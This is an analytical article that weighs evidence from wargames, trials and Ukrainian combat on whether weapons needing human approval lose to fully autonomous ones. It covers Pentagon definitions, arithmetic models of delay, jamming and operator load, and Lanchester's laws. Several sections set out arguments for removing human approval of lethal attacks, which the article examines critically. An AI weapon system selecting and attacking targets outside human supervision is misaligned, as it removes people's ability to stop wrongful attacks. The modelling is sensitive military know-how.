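# Do human-supervised weapons lose to fully autonomous ones? The evidence from wargames, trials and combat

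## What does it mean to take the human out of an attack?

Once someone has switched it on, an autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets by itself. Few weapons in use today work that way all the time. *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, reports that in Ukraine, where officials credit drones with more than four-fifths of the enemy targets destroyed by the end of 2025, a person still picks the target or watches over the attack in most cases, and software helps with the flying. Governments disagree about whether to keep people in that role. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, describes a growing number of states and campaign groups that want to regulate or ban autonomous weapons on ethical grounds.

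Besides the ethical dispute, there is a military one over whether a force that makes its weapons wait for human approval loses to a force that doesn't. If it does, human control means losing battles, and a country in a hard war may give it up. Otherwise, a country can keep human control with little military disadvantage.

An army can move its soldiers out of danger and still have them decide what to attack. The Cipher Brief reports that in late 2025 armed Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions in place of infantry for 45 consecutive days, while operators controlled them remotely from safe locations. That is a large military gain, but the dispute over whether human-supervised weapons lose to fully autonomous ones is about the decision to attack a particular target. Seeing where that decision is made requires breaking an attack into its steps.

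### One attack, step by step

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is a small aircraft that carries explosives, which a pilot flies using video from its camera. *Defining Autonomy* (Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) describes the usual crew. A pilot flies the drone, someone else watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack. One drone hitting one target therefore takes three to six people.

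Suppose such a crew is after supply trucks behind the front. First, a reconnaissance drone *searches* along a road, steered by a person watching the screen or by software following a set pattern. Then a person or an image-recognition program *detects* that a dark patch under the trees is a vehicle. *Identifying* the vehicle is harder, because it may be a truck or a tractor, the enemy's or one's own, working or burnt out. Software already does much of this sifting. According to The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Avengers program picks out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and people then check its finds.

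The crew now *selects* one of the three trucks it can see, and the commander *authorises* the attack by deciding that this truck may be hit, given what is parked beside it and who may be inside. In a small crew, the same person may do both at once. They become separate steps when software proposes a target and a person says yes or no.

The remaining steps are mostly flying. Either the pilot *guides* the drone to the truck by hand, or a tracking program does it after the pilot has marked the truck on the screen. At the *strike*, a pilot with a working video link has a last chance to break off, for example because a bus has pulled up. Another drone then observes the result, and a person or a program *assesses* whether the truck is out of action. If they wrongly conclude that it isn't, the next drone is sent to attack a wreck.

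Software could do seven of these eight steps and the attack would still wait for a person.

### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. In *The End of the Loop* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, traces the usual definitions to a 2012 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. As he gives them, a weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while an operator supervises and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without human input.

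DiNapoli thinks the loop is no longer a useful image. One strong objection is that a person's place in, on or out of the loop depends on which task the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on it if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The US Air Force's planned uncrewed wingmen raise the same problem. As a former Air Force secretary described it, the pilot of a crewed jet will call the play and the uncrewed aircraft will carry it out. Some would put that pilot on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of it.

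To keep the terms clear, the loop should cover a single engagement, meaning one attack on one target. A pilot who sends an uncrewed jet to clear an area of enemy aircraft and approves each shot is then in the loop. A pilot who doesn't approve shots but can call the jet off is on the loop. If the radio is dead, the pilot can do neither and is out of the loop.

The labels also don't measure how well the person does the job, and a tighter definition wouldn't fix that. An analyst who clicks "approve" on hundreds of machine recommendations, with seconds for each, is formally in the loop. The Cipher Brief suggests treating an approval rate near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning sign. This is a sensible check on any trial too, because if the people in the supervised group never rejected a target, the trial measured the delay they caused but not the value of their judgement.

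### The Pentagon's definition

The best-known official definition comes from the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. The publicly available version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...".

The Pentagon's definition of "autonomous" includes "operator-supervised" weapons, whose operators can step in and end an attack. It is therefore broader than "fully autonomous", which in the dispute over which weapons win has to mean that nobody can approve or stop the individual attack.

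| Place of the human | What the person can do in one attack | Nearest term in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Must approve the target first | Semi-autonomous |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop the attack | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Out of the loop | Neither | Autonomous, without operator supervision |

The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. The weapon may still do much by itself, such as tracking possible targets, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and homing in. Even a "fire and forget" missile, which no one can call back, counts as semi-autonomous if the crew uses it in a way that makes it likely to find only the target they chose. An operator may also select a group, such as one particular formation of tanks, and let the weapon attack any tank in it. But a weapon sent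 to attack any tank of a certain model is selecting its own targets, because the operator has specified only a class of target.

The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that it prohibits no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces field it, though the deputy secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people.

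In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the department, now also called the Department of War, 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. That deadline passed on 3 September. No public report of a new version had come to light by early December 2026, though one may exist.

### Four things that go by the name of autonomy

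Press reports and manufacturers call a drone autonomous for at least four different abilities, and each one cures a different trouble.

Navigation gets the weapon to the right area when satellite positioning fails or the radio link drops. Terminal guidance steers it over the last stretch to a target, usually one a person has already marked, which compensates for poor piloting or video that breaks up near the ground. Target selection is the choice of which object or person to attack, and automating it removes the need to wait for a human. Coordination among weapons keeps drones from colliding or going after the same truck, and divides up tasks that would overwhelm a human staff.

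Software that coordinates drones can start selecting targets without anyone announcing the change. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, CSIS reports, and relies on battle-management software called Delta to show who is flying what and where. People still make the decision when a program only assigns drones to targets on a list they have approved, but the program makes it if it also writes the list, even if no single drone can choose a target. Bondar and Mande expect such software to make the decision to strike before long, and they want the Pentagon's definition to cover the software as well as the munition.

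A gain from one of these abilities doesn't show that another will also bring a gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crew picks a genuine target 95 times in 100 and, steering by hand, hits 40 per cent of the targets it picks. That gives 38 good hits per 100 drones. Terminal guidance that raises the hit rate to 80 per cent doubles the figure to 76. If software then chooses the targets too, and does so as well as the crew did, the figure stays at 76. If the software mistakes wrecks and decoys for live trucks and picks a genuine target only 70 times in 100, the figure falls to 56.

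Waiting for approval can also let targets escape. If one truck in five drives off during the wait, the guided drone crew's 76 falls to about 61. The increase from 38 to 76 doesn't show whether the software would beat that, because the result depends on how well the software chooses targets.

### Two claims about winning

Some officers and analysts hold that supervision loses fights, mostly citing speed, broken radio links and a shortage of operators. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then commander of North American air defence, told a Senate committee in 2020 that the forces had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to decide at "the speed of relevance". Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, doubted in 2024 that a human could stay in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli quotes both. Bondar and Mande of CSIS also argue that Russia learns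 from every engagement with its autonomous drones, and that the United States cannot match that experience by deliberating. But they are inconsistent about how autonomous Russia's drones are. They write that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from end to end, with Russia's V2U the closest, and later in the same paper that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

Most of these people ask for less autonomy than the slogan suggests. O'Shaughnessy wanted a human to be able to step in and to keep making the decisions that morally require one. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring human approval for every intercept in a mass drone attack can lead to deaths, and its example is Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which it presents as supervised autonomy. These arguments against approving each shot lend little support to the stronger claim that a weapon no human can stop will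 beat one that remains under human supervision.

The rival claim is that human-supervised teams beat fully autonomous weapons despite the delay a person adds. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, argued in *Centaur Warfighting* (2016) for combining the precision and reliability of machines with the flexibility of people. Software that picks its own targets may do very well in the conditions its makers foresaw but fail sharply in others, and an enemy has every reason to create those other conditions.

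Many defenders of human control make arguments that could hold even if supervised weapons always lost. Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge of Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to keep people in the loop because, under the law of war, someone is expected to weigh harm to civilians against military gain. DiNapoli's own case for "meaningful human control" is also about regulation.

The claims about winning may also both be true, but of different fights, because "losing" can mean losing a duel, a battle or a war. Half a second can decide a duel between two aircraft, or between a gun and an incoming missile. A battle is made of hundreds of such encounters, and its outcome also depends on how many weapons each side has, how many munitions it wastes on decoys and how often it hits its own forces. An army can lose most of the duels and still win the battle because it brought four times as many drones.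 The outcome of a war also depends on factories, allies and how fast each army learns. The argument about Russian learning is about wars, so a dogfight between two jets can't test it.

### The comparison that would answer the question

The cleanest test would send one type of drone, with the same navigation and guidance software throughout, against one enemy. It would randomly split the sorties into three groups. In the first, a person must approve each target. In the second, the software needs no approval and nobody can intervene. In the third, a person watches and can stop the attack, which would separate the effect of requiring approval from the effect of allowing a veto. The enemy must be free to jam, hide, set out decoys and change its methods once it has seen what works. The trial should run with both a good radio link and a broken one, since the answer may well differ.

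The count would have to include right targets, wrong targets and targets that got away. The US Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, and explicitly says that this does not mean never engaging. By that standard, holding fire is not automatically a success.

The equipment for such a test exists. Noah Tan points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A trial could use one of those weapons in both halves and change only the rule governing its use. Yet researchers have seldom measured the difference this makes, and people who argue about it usually rely on one of three substitutes.

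One comparison is between remote control and autonomy. A drone that a pilot steers by radio can't be controlled when the radio fails, while a drone that flies itself carries on. But a supervised drone can also fly itself, with a person only approving or rejecting the attack, or choosing the target before launch. Comparing autonomy with remote control therefore mistakes the weaknesses of steering by radio for weaknesses of human judgement.

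Contests between an AI pilot and a human pilot show which flies and shoots better, but they don't include the supervised alternative, which is the same AI pilot with a person who must clear it to fire.

The most striking figures from Ukraine come from comparing guided drones with manual ones. If a person chose the target in both cases, an army can get the improvement in hits, however large, while keeping people in the loop.

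## How could waiting for a human cost a fight?

Waiting for a person's approval can weaken a weapon in four ways. Approval may come too late, or radio jamming may block it. One person may have too many weapons to follow. People may also reject an unfamiliar tactic that would have worked. In Breaking Defense's *Let Your Robots Off The Leash*, experts at a US Army conference, including one from a simulation programme called SESU, describe all of these problems except having too many weapons to follow, and one speaker predicts that an army that slows its software to human speed will lose. Whether it would lose depends on how long approval takes, how many hits it prevents and how many operators it requires, which simple arithmetic can roughly estimate.

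### Delay

The time defenders have to respond is the detection distance divided by the attacker's closing speed. For example, a missile flying at 300 metres per second would arrive 67 seconds after radar detected it 20 km away. A small drone flying at 150 km/h is about seven times slower, but if the defenders notice it only 1 km away, they have 24 seconds.

Studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars provide some of the most relevant figures for how long a person needs. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* reports that drivers with less than about three seconds can't form even a minimal picture of what is happening, and that drivers given more time understand more, up to about seven seconds. ARI, an American policy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation and a lethal attack, with waivers for commanders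 and exemptions for defences against incoming munitions. Drivers are only roughly comparable to soldiers, though. An air-defence operator may have to work out whether a blip is a friendly aircraft, so seven seconds is probably enough only for a yes or no in a clear case.

The defenders can't spend the whole 67 or 24 seconds on approval either. They have to track the attacker, aim, and hit it far enough away that the wreckage does no harm. With illustrative figures for those steps, the time budget looks like this:

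| | Missile | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 67 s | 24 s |
| Time until the last safe point to hit it | 50 s (5 km away) | 19 s (200 m away) |
| Tracking, aiming and the interceptor's or bullets' flight | 18 s | 9 s |
| Left for approval | 32 s | 10 s |

A seven-second approval fits within the time available in both cases. It leaves 25 seconds against the missile, perhaps enough for another shot if the first one misses, but only three against the drone. If two drones arrive together and one person checks them in turn, the second approval comes four seconds too late. Removing the person would solve this, but so would a better sensor, since spotting the drones at 2 km adds 24 seconds. A better sensor would not give a tank crew time to approve a shot at a rocket from a nearby launcher. ARI says that systems that shoot down such rockets do it in milliseconds, so its proposal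 exempts them.

When both sides can shoot, waiting for a human may give the enemy the first shot. Suppose two armed robots take turns to fire, and each shot destroys the other robot with probability q. The robot that fires first then wins with probability 1/(2 − q). The robot that had to wait wins 44 per cent of the duels if q is 0.2, but only 9 per cent if q is 0.9. The delay therefore matters far more when the weapons are accurate.

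But a person can often do the thinking before the shooting starts. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, divide a fight into two phases. In the first, the opponents size each other up, and in the second they exchange rapid strikes, when stopping to think loses time. They imagine people doing more of the work in the first phase and machines more in the second. If a commander approves the enemy robot as a target while it is still out of range, the friendly robot loses no time when the two meet. Feldman and his co-authors don't expect this division of labour to last, because software may eventually assess the enemy faster than people can follow. They base their model on an analogy with hand-to-hand combat, not on measurements.

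In slower attacks, human approval takes up only a small part of the total time. The Pentagon's Maven software picks out possible targets in images and other data, and people decide what to do with them. Breaking Defense reports that in one exercise, a targeting cell using Maven cut the time from first sensing a target to attacking it from hours to minutes. Removing a seven-second approval from a process that still takes minutes would save little more time.

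### A broken link

A supervised weapon can't attack if it can't reach its supervisor. The supervisor also needs at least one clear picture of the target, and often video. Sending these takes much more bandwidth than sending a yes or no, and is easier to disrupt.

Let p be the chance that approval arrives in time, and h the chance that the weapon hits once a person has approved. A weapon that waits for approval then hits with probability p × h. Let a be the chance that an autonomous weapon finds and hits a valid target. Counting only hits on valid targets, autonomy is ahead if

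a > p × h.

Suppose jamming blocks half of all approvals, so p is 0.5, and approved attacks hit 80 per cent of the time. The threshold is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so even a fairly bad autonomous weapon could do better by hitting more than 40 per cent of the time.

But the crew in this example needs a working link until late in the attack. They could instead approve the target earlier, while the drone is still high up and the video is clear, and let tracking software steer it the rest of the way. Suppose 90 per cent of approvals now get through and the software hits 75 per cent of the time, slightly less often than before because nobody can correct it. The supervised weapon's chance of a hit is then 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the threshold for autonomy rises by more than two-thirds.

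The accuracy required in target selection rises just as steeply when the crew can approve early. If the autonomous weapon has the same tracking software, with the same 75 per cent chance of hitting whatever it goes for, it has to pick a valid target more than 53 per cent of the time (0.40 / 0.75 = 0.53) to beat the crew that needs the link until late, and more than 90 per cent of the time to beat the crew that approves early.

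Early approval has a drawback, because nobody can call the drone off once the link is lost. The target may also drive out of sight, and the tracking software may not find it again. Crews can raise p in other ways, such as by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, and anything that raises p raises the threshold.

An army could also keep the person deciding while the link works and let the weapon choose for itself only when the link fails. The weapon's chance of a hit would then be p × h + (1 − p) × a. With p at 0.5, h at 0.8 and a at 0.5, that comes to 0.65, which is better than full autonomy at 0.50 and almost as good as early approval. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) calls the loss of communications the strongest operational case for removing the human, because the alternative is a weapon that does nothing. It also points out that nobody can recall the weapon once communications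 are lost, so a software error is most dangerous then.

The inequality leaves those errors out. Suppose the autonomous weapon hits a valid target 50 per cent of the time and the wrong thing 20 per cent of the time, and a commander counts each wrong hit as cancelling one good one. Its score falls from 0.50 to 0.30, below the 0.40 of the badly jammed supervised weapon, if the supervisor makes no such mistakes. A fair count would also deduct supervisors' mistakes, since they do make them. If the wrong thing is a friendly vehicle, a commander may want to deduct far more than one good hit.

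### More weapons than one person can watch

If each drone needs its own pilot, the number of pilots limits the number of drones. Engineers call the number of robots that one person can run at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it as

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to deal with it. The "plus one" is the robot the operator is dealing with now, while the others carry on.

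A drone that a pilot steers by hand has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is one. If a drone instead searches by itself for, say, ten minutes and then needs 20 seconds of a person's time to approve or reject a possible target, its fan-out is 600/20 + 1 = 31. The gain comes from automating the flying and the search, while a person still approves every attack.

In practice the figure would be lower. As the number of robots grows, the operator spends longer deciding which one needs help and remembering what it was doing. Olsen and Goodrich think this catching up probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. If it stretches each interaction from 20 seconds to 60, the fan-out of the search drones drops from 31 to 11. Catching up takes even longer with a mix of robots, because the operator has to recall what each type can do. Operators who don't trust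 a robot also step in sooner than they need to. Sometimes the job sets the limit, since a thirty-first drone adds nothing on a road with two trucks.

Later researchers found that the formula overestimates how many robots one person can handle. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that it assumes ideal conditions, in which an operator attends to one robot after another and false alarms never interrupt. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tested the two most common versions in an experiment, and both gave numbers that were too high. The robots' abilities set only an upper bound, and the real number falls further below it the more a person misjudges how long a robot can cope alone. Even so, *GURU* (2026) cites field studies for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots, though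 with a workload that repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload.

An average also doesn't show when several requests arrive at once. If five drones find trucks at the same moment and one operator takes 20 seconds to check each, the fifth drone waits 100 seconds for an answer, and its truck may have left by then. The operator can avoid the delay by checking less carefully, but then human approval adds little.

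More staff can avoid both problems. Breaking Defense reports that US Army leaders want units to make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to attack and which to dismiss. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each, less than ARI's proposed minimum. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 decisions an hour would take six people working without a break. A large unit could probably spare six people, but a small one with dozens of drones might not be able to.

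### Tactics that a person would turn down

Software can learn to fight by playing simulated battles against itself and keeping the tactics that win. The experts at the Army conference described programs that find tactics no human would have thought of, as game-playing programs have done in chess, Go and StarCraft. If people constantly direct such a program, it will use only tactics that people can think of.

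An officer who rejects a program's strange tactic gives up an advantage only if the tactic also works outside the simulation. Suppose a familiar tactic wins 60 per cent of fights, while a strange one wins 80 per cent if the simulation is accurate but 20 per cent if the program was exploiting a quirk in it. The strange tactic is then more likely to win only if the simulation has more than a two-thirds chance of being accurate, since (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.67. The officer may refuse it out of timidity, or may have noticed a flaw in the simulation, such as an enemy that never hides. Breaking Defense reports that most of the odd tactics programs try don't work even in simulation, and that the good ones emerge only after thousands or millions of games.

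Those games take place before the battle. Feldman and his co-authors note that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, trained for about 40 days and played 29 million games against itself. They argue that the striking phase of a fight leaves no time to search for new solutions. An army can therefore study a strange tactic beforehand, try it in an exercise and approve it as it would a new drill for soldiers.

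A person who must approve the drones' targets need not also approve their route, their formation or which drone goes first. Requiring that approval rules out a new tactic only if it involves new kinds of targets or works too fast for anyone to approve them. Of the four mechanisms, this one seems the easiest to avoid while keeping a person in charge of the attack.

### From one duel to a battle

Suppose supervision makes each weapon 20 per cent less effective overall. Whether the supervised force loses the battle depends on how many weapons it has and how strongly numbers affect the outcome.

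Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked on a similar problem at the start of the First World War. In a battle of aimed fire, where every weapon can shoot at any enemy, each side loses weapons at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Call the supervised force Blue and the autonomous force Red. Let B and R be their numbers, b the rate at which one Blue weapon destroys Red ones, and r the rate at which one Red weapon destroys Blue ones. Then

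dB/dt = −r × R and dR/dt = −b × B.

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that b × B² − r × R² stays constant throughout the battle. Blue wins a fight to the finish if this quantity is positive, and Red wins if it is negative. Lanchester's square law, from *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), therefore defines a force's fighting strength as the value of each unit times the square of the number of units.

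*Aggregated Combat Models* (Caldwell, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) explains that an extra weapon in such a battle fires at the enemy and also draws some of the fire that would have hit the others, whereas making a weapon more powerful only increases the fire at the enemy. In Lanchester's own example, a machine-gunner does as much damage as 16 riflemen. But the enemy concentrates its fire on the gunner, who survives a quarter as long as four riflemen would. Replacing 1,000 riflemen therefore takes 250 gunners, even though 63 would do as much damage.

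If supervision makes each Blue weapon 20 per cent less effective than a Red one, b is 0.8 times r. The two sides are evenly matched when 0.8 × B² = R², so Blue needs about 12 per cent more weapons than Red (√(1/0.8) ≈ 1.12).

Numbers count for less if the battle is a series of one-on-one duels, or if both sides fire blindly into an area. Fighting strength is then the value of each unit times the number of units, which is Lanchester's linear law. Blue needs 25 per cent more weapons (1/0.8 = 1.25).

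| Effectiveness each supervised weapon loses | Extra weapons needed, square law | Extra weapons needed, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 12% | 25% |
| 47% | 37% | 88% |

The first and last rows match the two crews in the jamming example, assuming the autonomous weapon they face never picks a wrong target and hits 75 per cent of the time. Compared with that weapon, the crew that approves early loses 10 per cent and the crew that needs its link until late loses 47 per cent. How an army arranges its supervision can therefore matter more than whether it has any.

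If 100 supervised weapons fight 100 autonomous ones to the finish, the autonomous side wins with about 45 left under the square law, which describes aimed fire, and with 20 left under the linear law. The supervised side needs fewer extra weapons to make up for its handicap under the square law, but the handicap does more damage there if it doesn't bring them.

The square law is a poor model when weapons can't find the enemy, can't all get within range, or waste shots on targets already destroyed. Lanchester warned that it fails when soldiers fire into an area instead of aiming at individuals, and that it is only approximate for small numbers. The linear law is a poor model when several weapons can attack one at the same time, as drone crews try to do.

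In an ambush, each side can follow a different law. In Caldwell and colleagues' equations, the exposed force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, while the hidden force's strength grows in proportion to its numbers. To make up for a 20 per cent loss of effectiveness, a hidden force would need 25 per cent more weapons and an exposed force 12 per cent more. When single-use drones attack trucks that can't shoot back, the number of hits is the number of drones times the chance that each one hits. Neither law describes this case, but making up for a 20 per cent loss of effectiveness again takes 25 per cent more drones.

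Both laws also leave out much of what the dispute is about. Caldwell and colleagues list command, control and communications among the missing factors, along with supply, movement and changes in effectiveness during the battle. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) reports that simulations based on Lanchester's equations diverge from the records of real battles. So the 12 and 25 per cent figures can help us judge whether a handicap is large or small, but not predict who would win.

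The extra weapons also need supervisors, so 12 per cent more drones may mean 12 per cent more operators, and trained people can be harder to replace than drones. Adding weapons cannot compensate if waiting makes each one useless. If an incoming rocket arrives before any person could approve a shot at it, no gun that has to wait for approval will fire in time, however many there are.

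## What have ground-combat simulations and wargames found?

The 20 per cent handicap in those calculations was invented. No published figure has been found for how much human approval handicaps a ground force in battle, although American researchers have simulated ground combat with robots for years and some have drawn firm conclusions about human control. Simulations seem well suited to producing such a figure, since researchers can run the same battle hundreds of times, change one thing and count the losses.

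In a computer simulation, software works out who sees and hits whom, while in a tabletop wargame people do this with maps, markers and tables of odds. In both, the designers have to decide beforehand how often the AI picks the right target and how long a person takes to approve one, and those choices can determine the outcome.

The accuracy that designers give the AI can determine which force wins a wargame. Suppose that checking every target prevents all attacks on the wrong thing, but makes a force lose 15 per cent of its good hits because some targets escape during the wait. If the AI recognises targets perfectly, the unchecked force wins by 100 good hits to 85. If the AI is right only 80 per cent of the time, and each wrong hit cancels a good one, the checked force wins by 68 to 60 (80 minus 20). The unchecked force wins only if the AI is right more than about 87 per cent of the time.

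### Soldiers who kept interrupting their robots

The forecast that an army will lose if it slows its software to human speed came from an expert on System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit (SESU), a programme that DARPA ran with the US Army. DARPA's web page on the programme, *SESU*, describes a unit of about 200 to 300 soldiers facing a much larger and better-armed enemy. Many cheap autonomous drones and ground robots would help the unit damage or delay that enemy.

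The expert spoke at an Army conference in October 2020 that journalists could cover only if they didn't name the speakers. According to Breaking Defense, the programme put an AI in charge of simulated swarms. Once it had a mission, a swarm was supposed to organise itself, recognise threats and targets, and deal with them. The real soldiers commanding the simulated robots "constantly" wanted to interrupt. The expert also complained about waiting for human approval, calling the time it took a person to check a picture and press the button "an eternity at machine speed".

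Nobody has published the data behind this finding, including the number of battles, either side's loss rate, how long the interruptions lasted and how well the simulated enemy could hide. DARPA lists the programme as complete and gives no results. The best-known version of the finding is also stronger than its source. Smithsonian magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* reported that the interruptions made units lose to companies with less human involvement. The Breaking Defense article it was summarising describes no such contest, but quotes a prediction that "we're going to lose".

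The soldiers' behaviour is the most believable part of the simulation. Nobody programmed them to meddle, so their meddling is some evidence of how people treat robots they don't yet trust. How much harm it did is less certain, because that depended on the simulated world. Breaking Defense calls that world radically simplified and says that AI could recognise and deal with targets there but not in the messy real one. If so, the simulated AI was near the top of the accuracy scale in the example above, where a human check wastes time and prevents few mistakes.

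Interrupting a swarm is also different from approving its targets. A soldier who keeps redirecting robots mid-task may slow them far more than one who waits for a request and answers yes or no. The Army could reduce the interruptions with training or a better control screen and still require a person to approve each attack. Without the data, there is no way to tell how much of the delay came from interruptions and how much from approvals.

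Some critics worried more about what armies would do with the finding than about whether it was right. Smithsonian magazine reports that Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, told New Scientist that human oversight would "evaporate almost immediately" under the pressure of war. The strategist Peter Singer noted that the United States opposed Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War but adopted it after Pearl Harbor. An army that believes the SESU forecast could drop human approval in the same way, even if the forecast is wrong.

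### RAND's remote-controlled robots

RAND, an American research institute, published a much better documented tabletop experiment, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020). Players fought two company-sized battles between American and Russian forces. The researchers changed the rules and odds of a commercial wargame to include robotic combat vehicles, which are small uncrewed tanks. People operated the robots remotely in one battle, and the robots were fully autonomous in the other.

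Cory Wallace, an Army major, and Kevin Mills, an Army civilian, give a good account of the game's rules in *Soggy Boots on Everest and Robotic Warfare*. Both disliked the lesson that others drew from the game, and both worked for organisations that develop robotic vehicles. In their account, an American rifle company with light and medium robots and drones attacked a Russian rifle company that held a concealed position in the Baltic states.

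In the first game, which used remote-controlled robots, a control vehicle could operate a robot only while it had a direct line of sight to it and the enemy was not attacking the radio link. Each vehicle could operate at most two robots, so the Americans could not mass them against one position. In the autonomous game, the robots moved to good positions, then detected, identified and attacked targets, all without human involvement.

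Tarraf and colleagues found that the remotely operated robots had "distinct disadvantages that were easily exploitable" compared with both the autonomous robots and ordinary crewed vehicles. John Keller (2021) points out one weakness in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics: an enemy who destroyed a crewed control vehicle also disabled its robots. Players sent the robots ahead as armed scouts and often used them openly as bait. The Russian side could mostly stay in place because the game had too little reconnaissance and artillery to force it to move.

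Much of this followed from the rules. Under them, jamming stopped all control, so p, the chance that approval gets through, was zero in the earlier inequality, a > p × h. Any autonomous weapon that ever hits a valid target is then ahead. The rules were also generous about the performance of the autonomous vehicles, which "never failed to do what the players wanted", according to the RAND report, as quoted by Wallace and Mills. Wallace and Mills call the result little more than a foregone conclusion, and that seems fair.

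In this game, crewed vehicles had clear advantages over remotely operated ones. A crewed tank has a human in the loop for every shot, so the game isn't evidence that human judgement loses battles. The remotely operated vehicles were weak because people had to control them through a fragile radio link, two at a time.

RAND did not play a game with supervised autonomy, in which robots drive and search by themselves but a person approves each target. Such robots could keep moving when their link dropped, and one control vehicle could probably run more than two of them. They might still have lost to the fully autonomous robots, but the two games RAND played don't show by how much.

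The experiment also had only two games, and one lucky shot can swing a company-sized battle. The participants kept discussing the robots' strengths and limits during play and changed how they used them, so some of the improvement in the autonomous game may have come from practice. Tarraf and colleagues wanted to show that putting soldiers and engineers around one table helps an army write realistic requirements for AI weapons, and didn't present the experiment as a measurement. In a journal version under the same title, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) repeat that the Army does not currently envision vehicles that attack without human intervention.

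### The case for fielding the weaker robot anyway

The journalist David Axe, writing in Forbes, concluded from RAND's games that it is better to use either people or self-steering robots than a compromise between them. Wallace and Mills replied in March 2021, arguing for fielding remotely operated vehicles immediately.

They argue mainly that armies learn slowly. American troops began using night-vision devices early in the Vietnam War, but the Army couldn't boast that it "owned the night" until the 1980s and 1990s, after much practice with poor equipment. If the Army waits for full autonomy before it buys robots, it will have good machines but won't know how to fight with them. There is also no agreed definition of full autonomy, so the wait might never end. In the meantime, soldiers will keep checking for chemical weapons and clearing obstacles under fire, which remote-controlled robots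 could do for them.

Wallace and Mills also say that the Army's live and virtual experiments have proved that robots make a formation deadlier and more likely to survive, but they give no figures. The rest of their argument doesn't depend on figures. They accept that a remotely operated robot is worse than a perfect autonomous one, but they compare the remotely operated robot with a soldier doing the same job. RAND's game did not make that comparison for the most dangerous tasks.

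The argument about practice may have a flaw. As night-vision goggles improved, soldiers kept using them in much the same way. But troops who spend ten years steering robots by hand may find it hard to stop once the robots can steer themselves, and the soldiers in the SESU simulations were already interrupting too much.

### A human-commanded force that won

The Army had run a more encouraging simulation at Fort Benning in 2019. Breaking Defense's *AI & Robots Crush Foes In Army Wargame* (2019) reports that Captain Philip Belanger and four subordinates commanded a simulated platoon of 40 foot soldiers against a defending company of about 120. The Army would normally give that job to a battalion of more than 600. Without robots, the attack "did not go well". With dozens of drones and ground robots, the platoon won repeatedly over nearly a dozen battles and lost no soldiers.

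Belanger's team gave the robots in this simulation an area to go to, and the robots found their own way there. They extended the range at which the team could find and attack the enemy from 500 metres to 5,000. People still planned and coordinated the assault, poorly at first. The drones rushed ahead, found the enemy and then had to wait for the slower ground robots, which gave the defenders time to prepare. By the second or third battle with the full set of robots, the players had learned to send everything in together. Belanger says the team added more control measures as it went on, and "more of … a human in the loop".

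Results at Fort Benning improved while human direction increased, but the SESU expert reported that human direction did harm. Practice could explain the improvement, and neither simulation included a test that would show whether human direction helped or hurt. The robots at Fort Benning never fought unsupervised for comparison, and Breaking Defense doesn't report who approved individual shots. The exercise does suggest that a force can get a very large gain from robots that move by themselves while people still run the attack.

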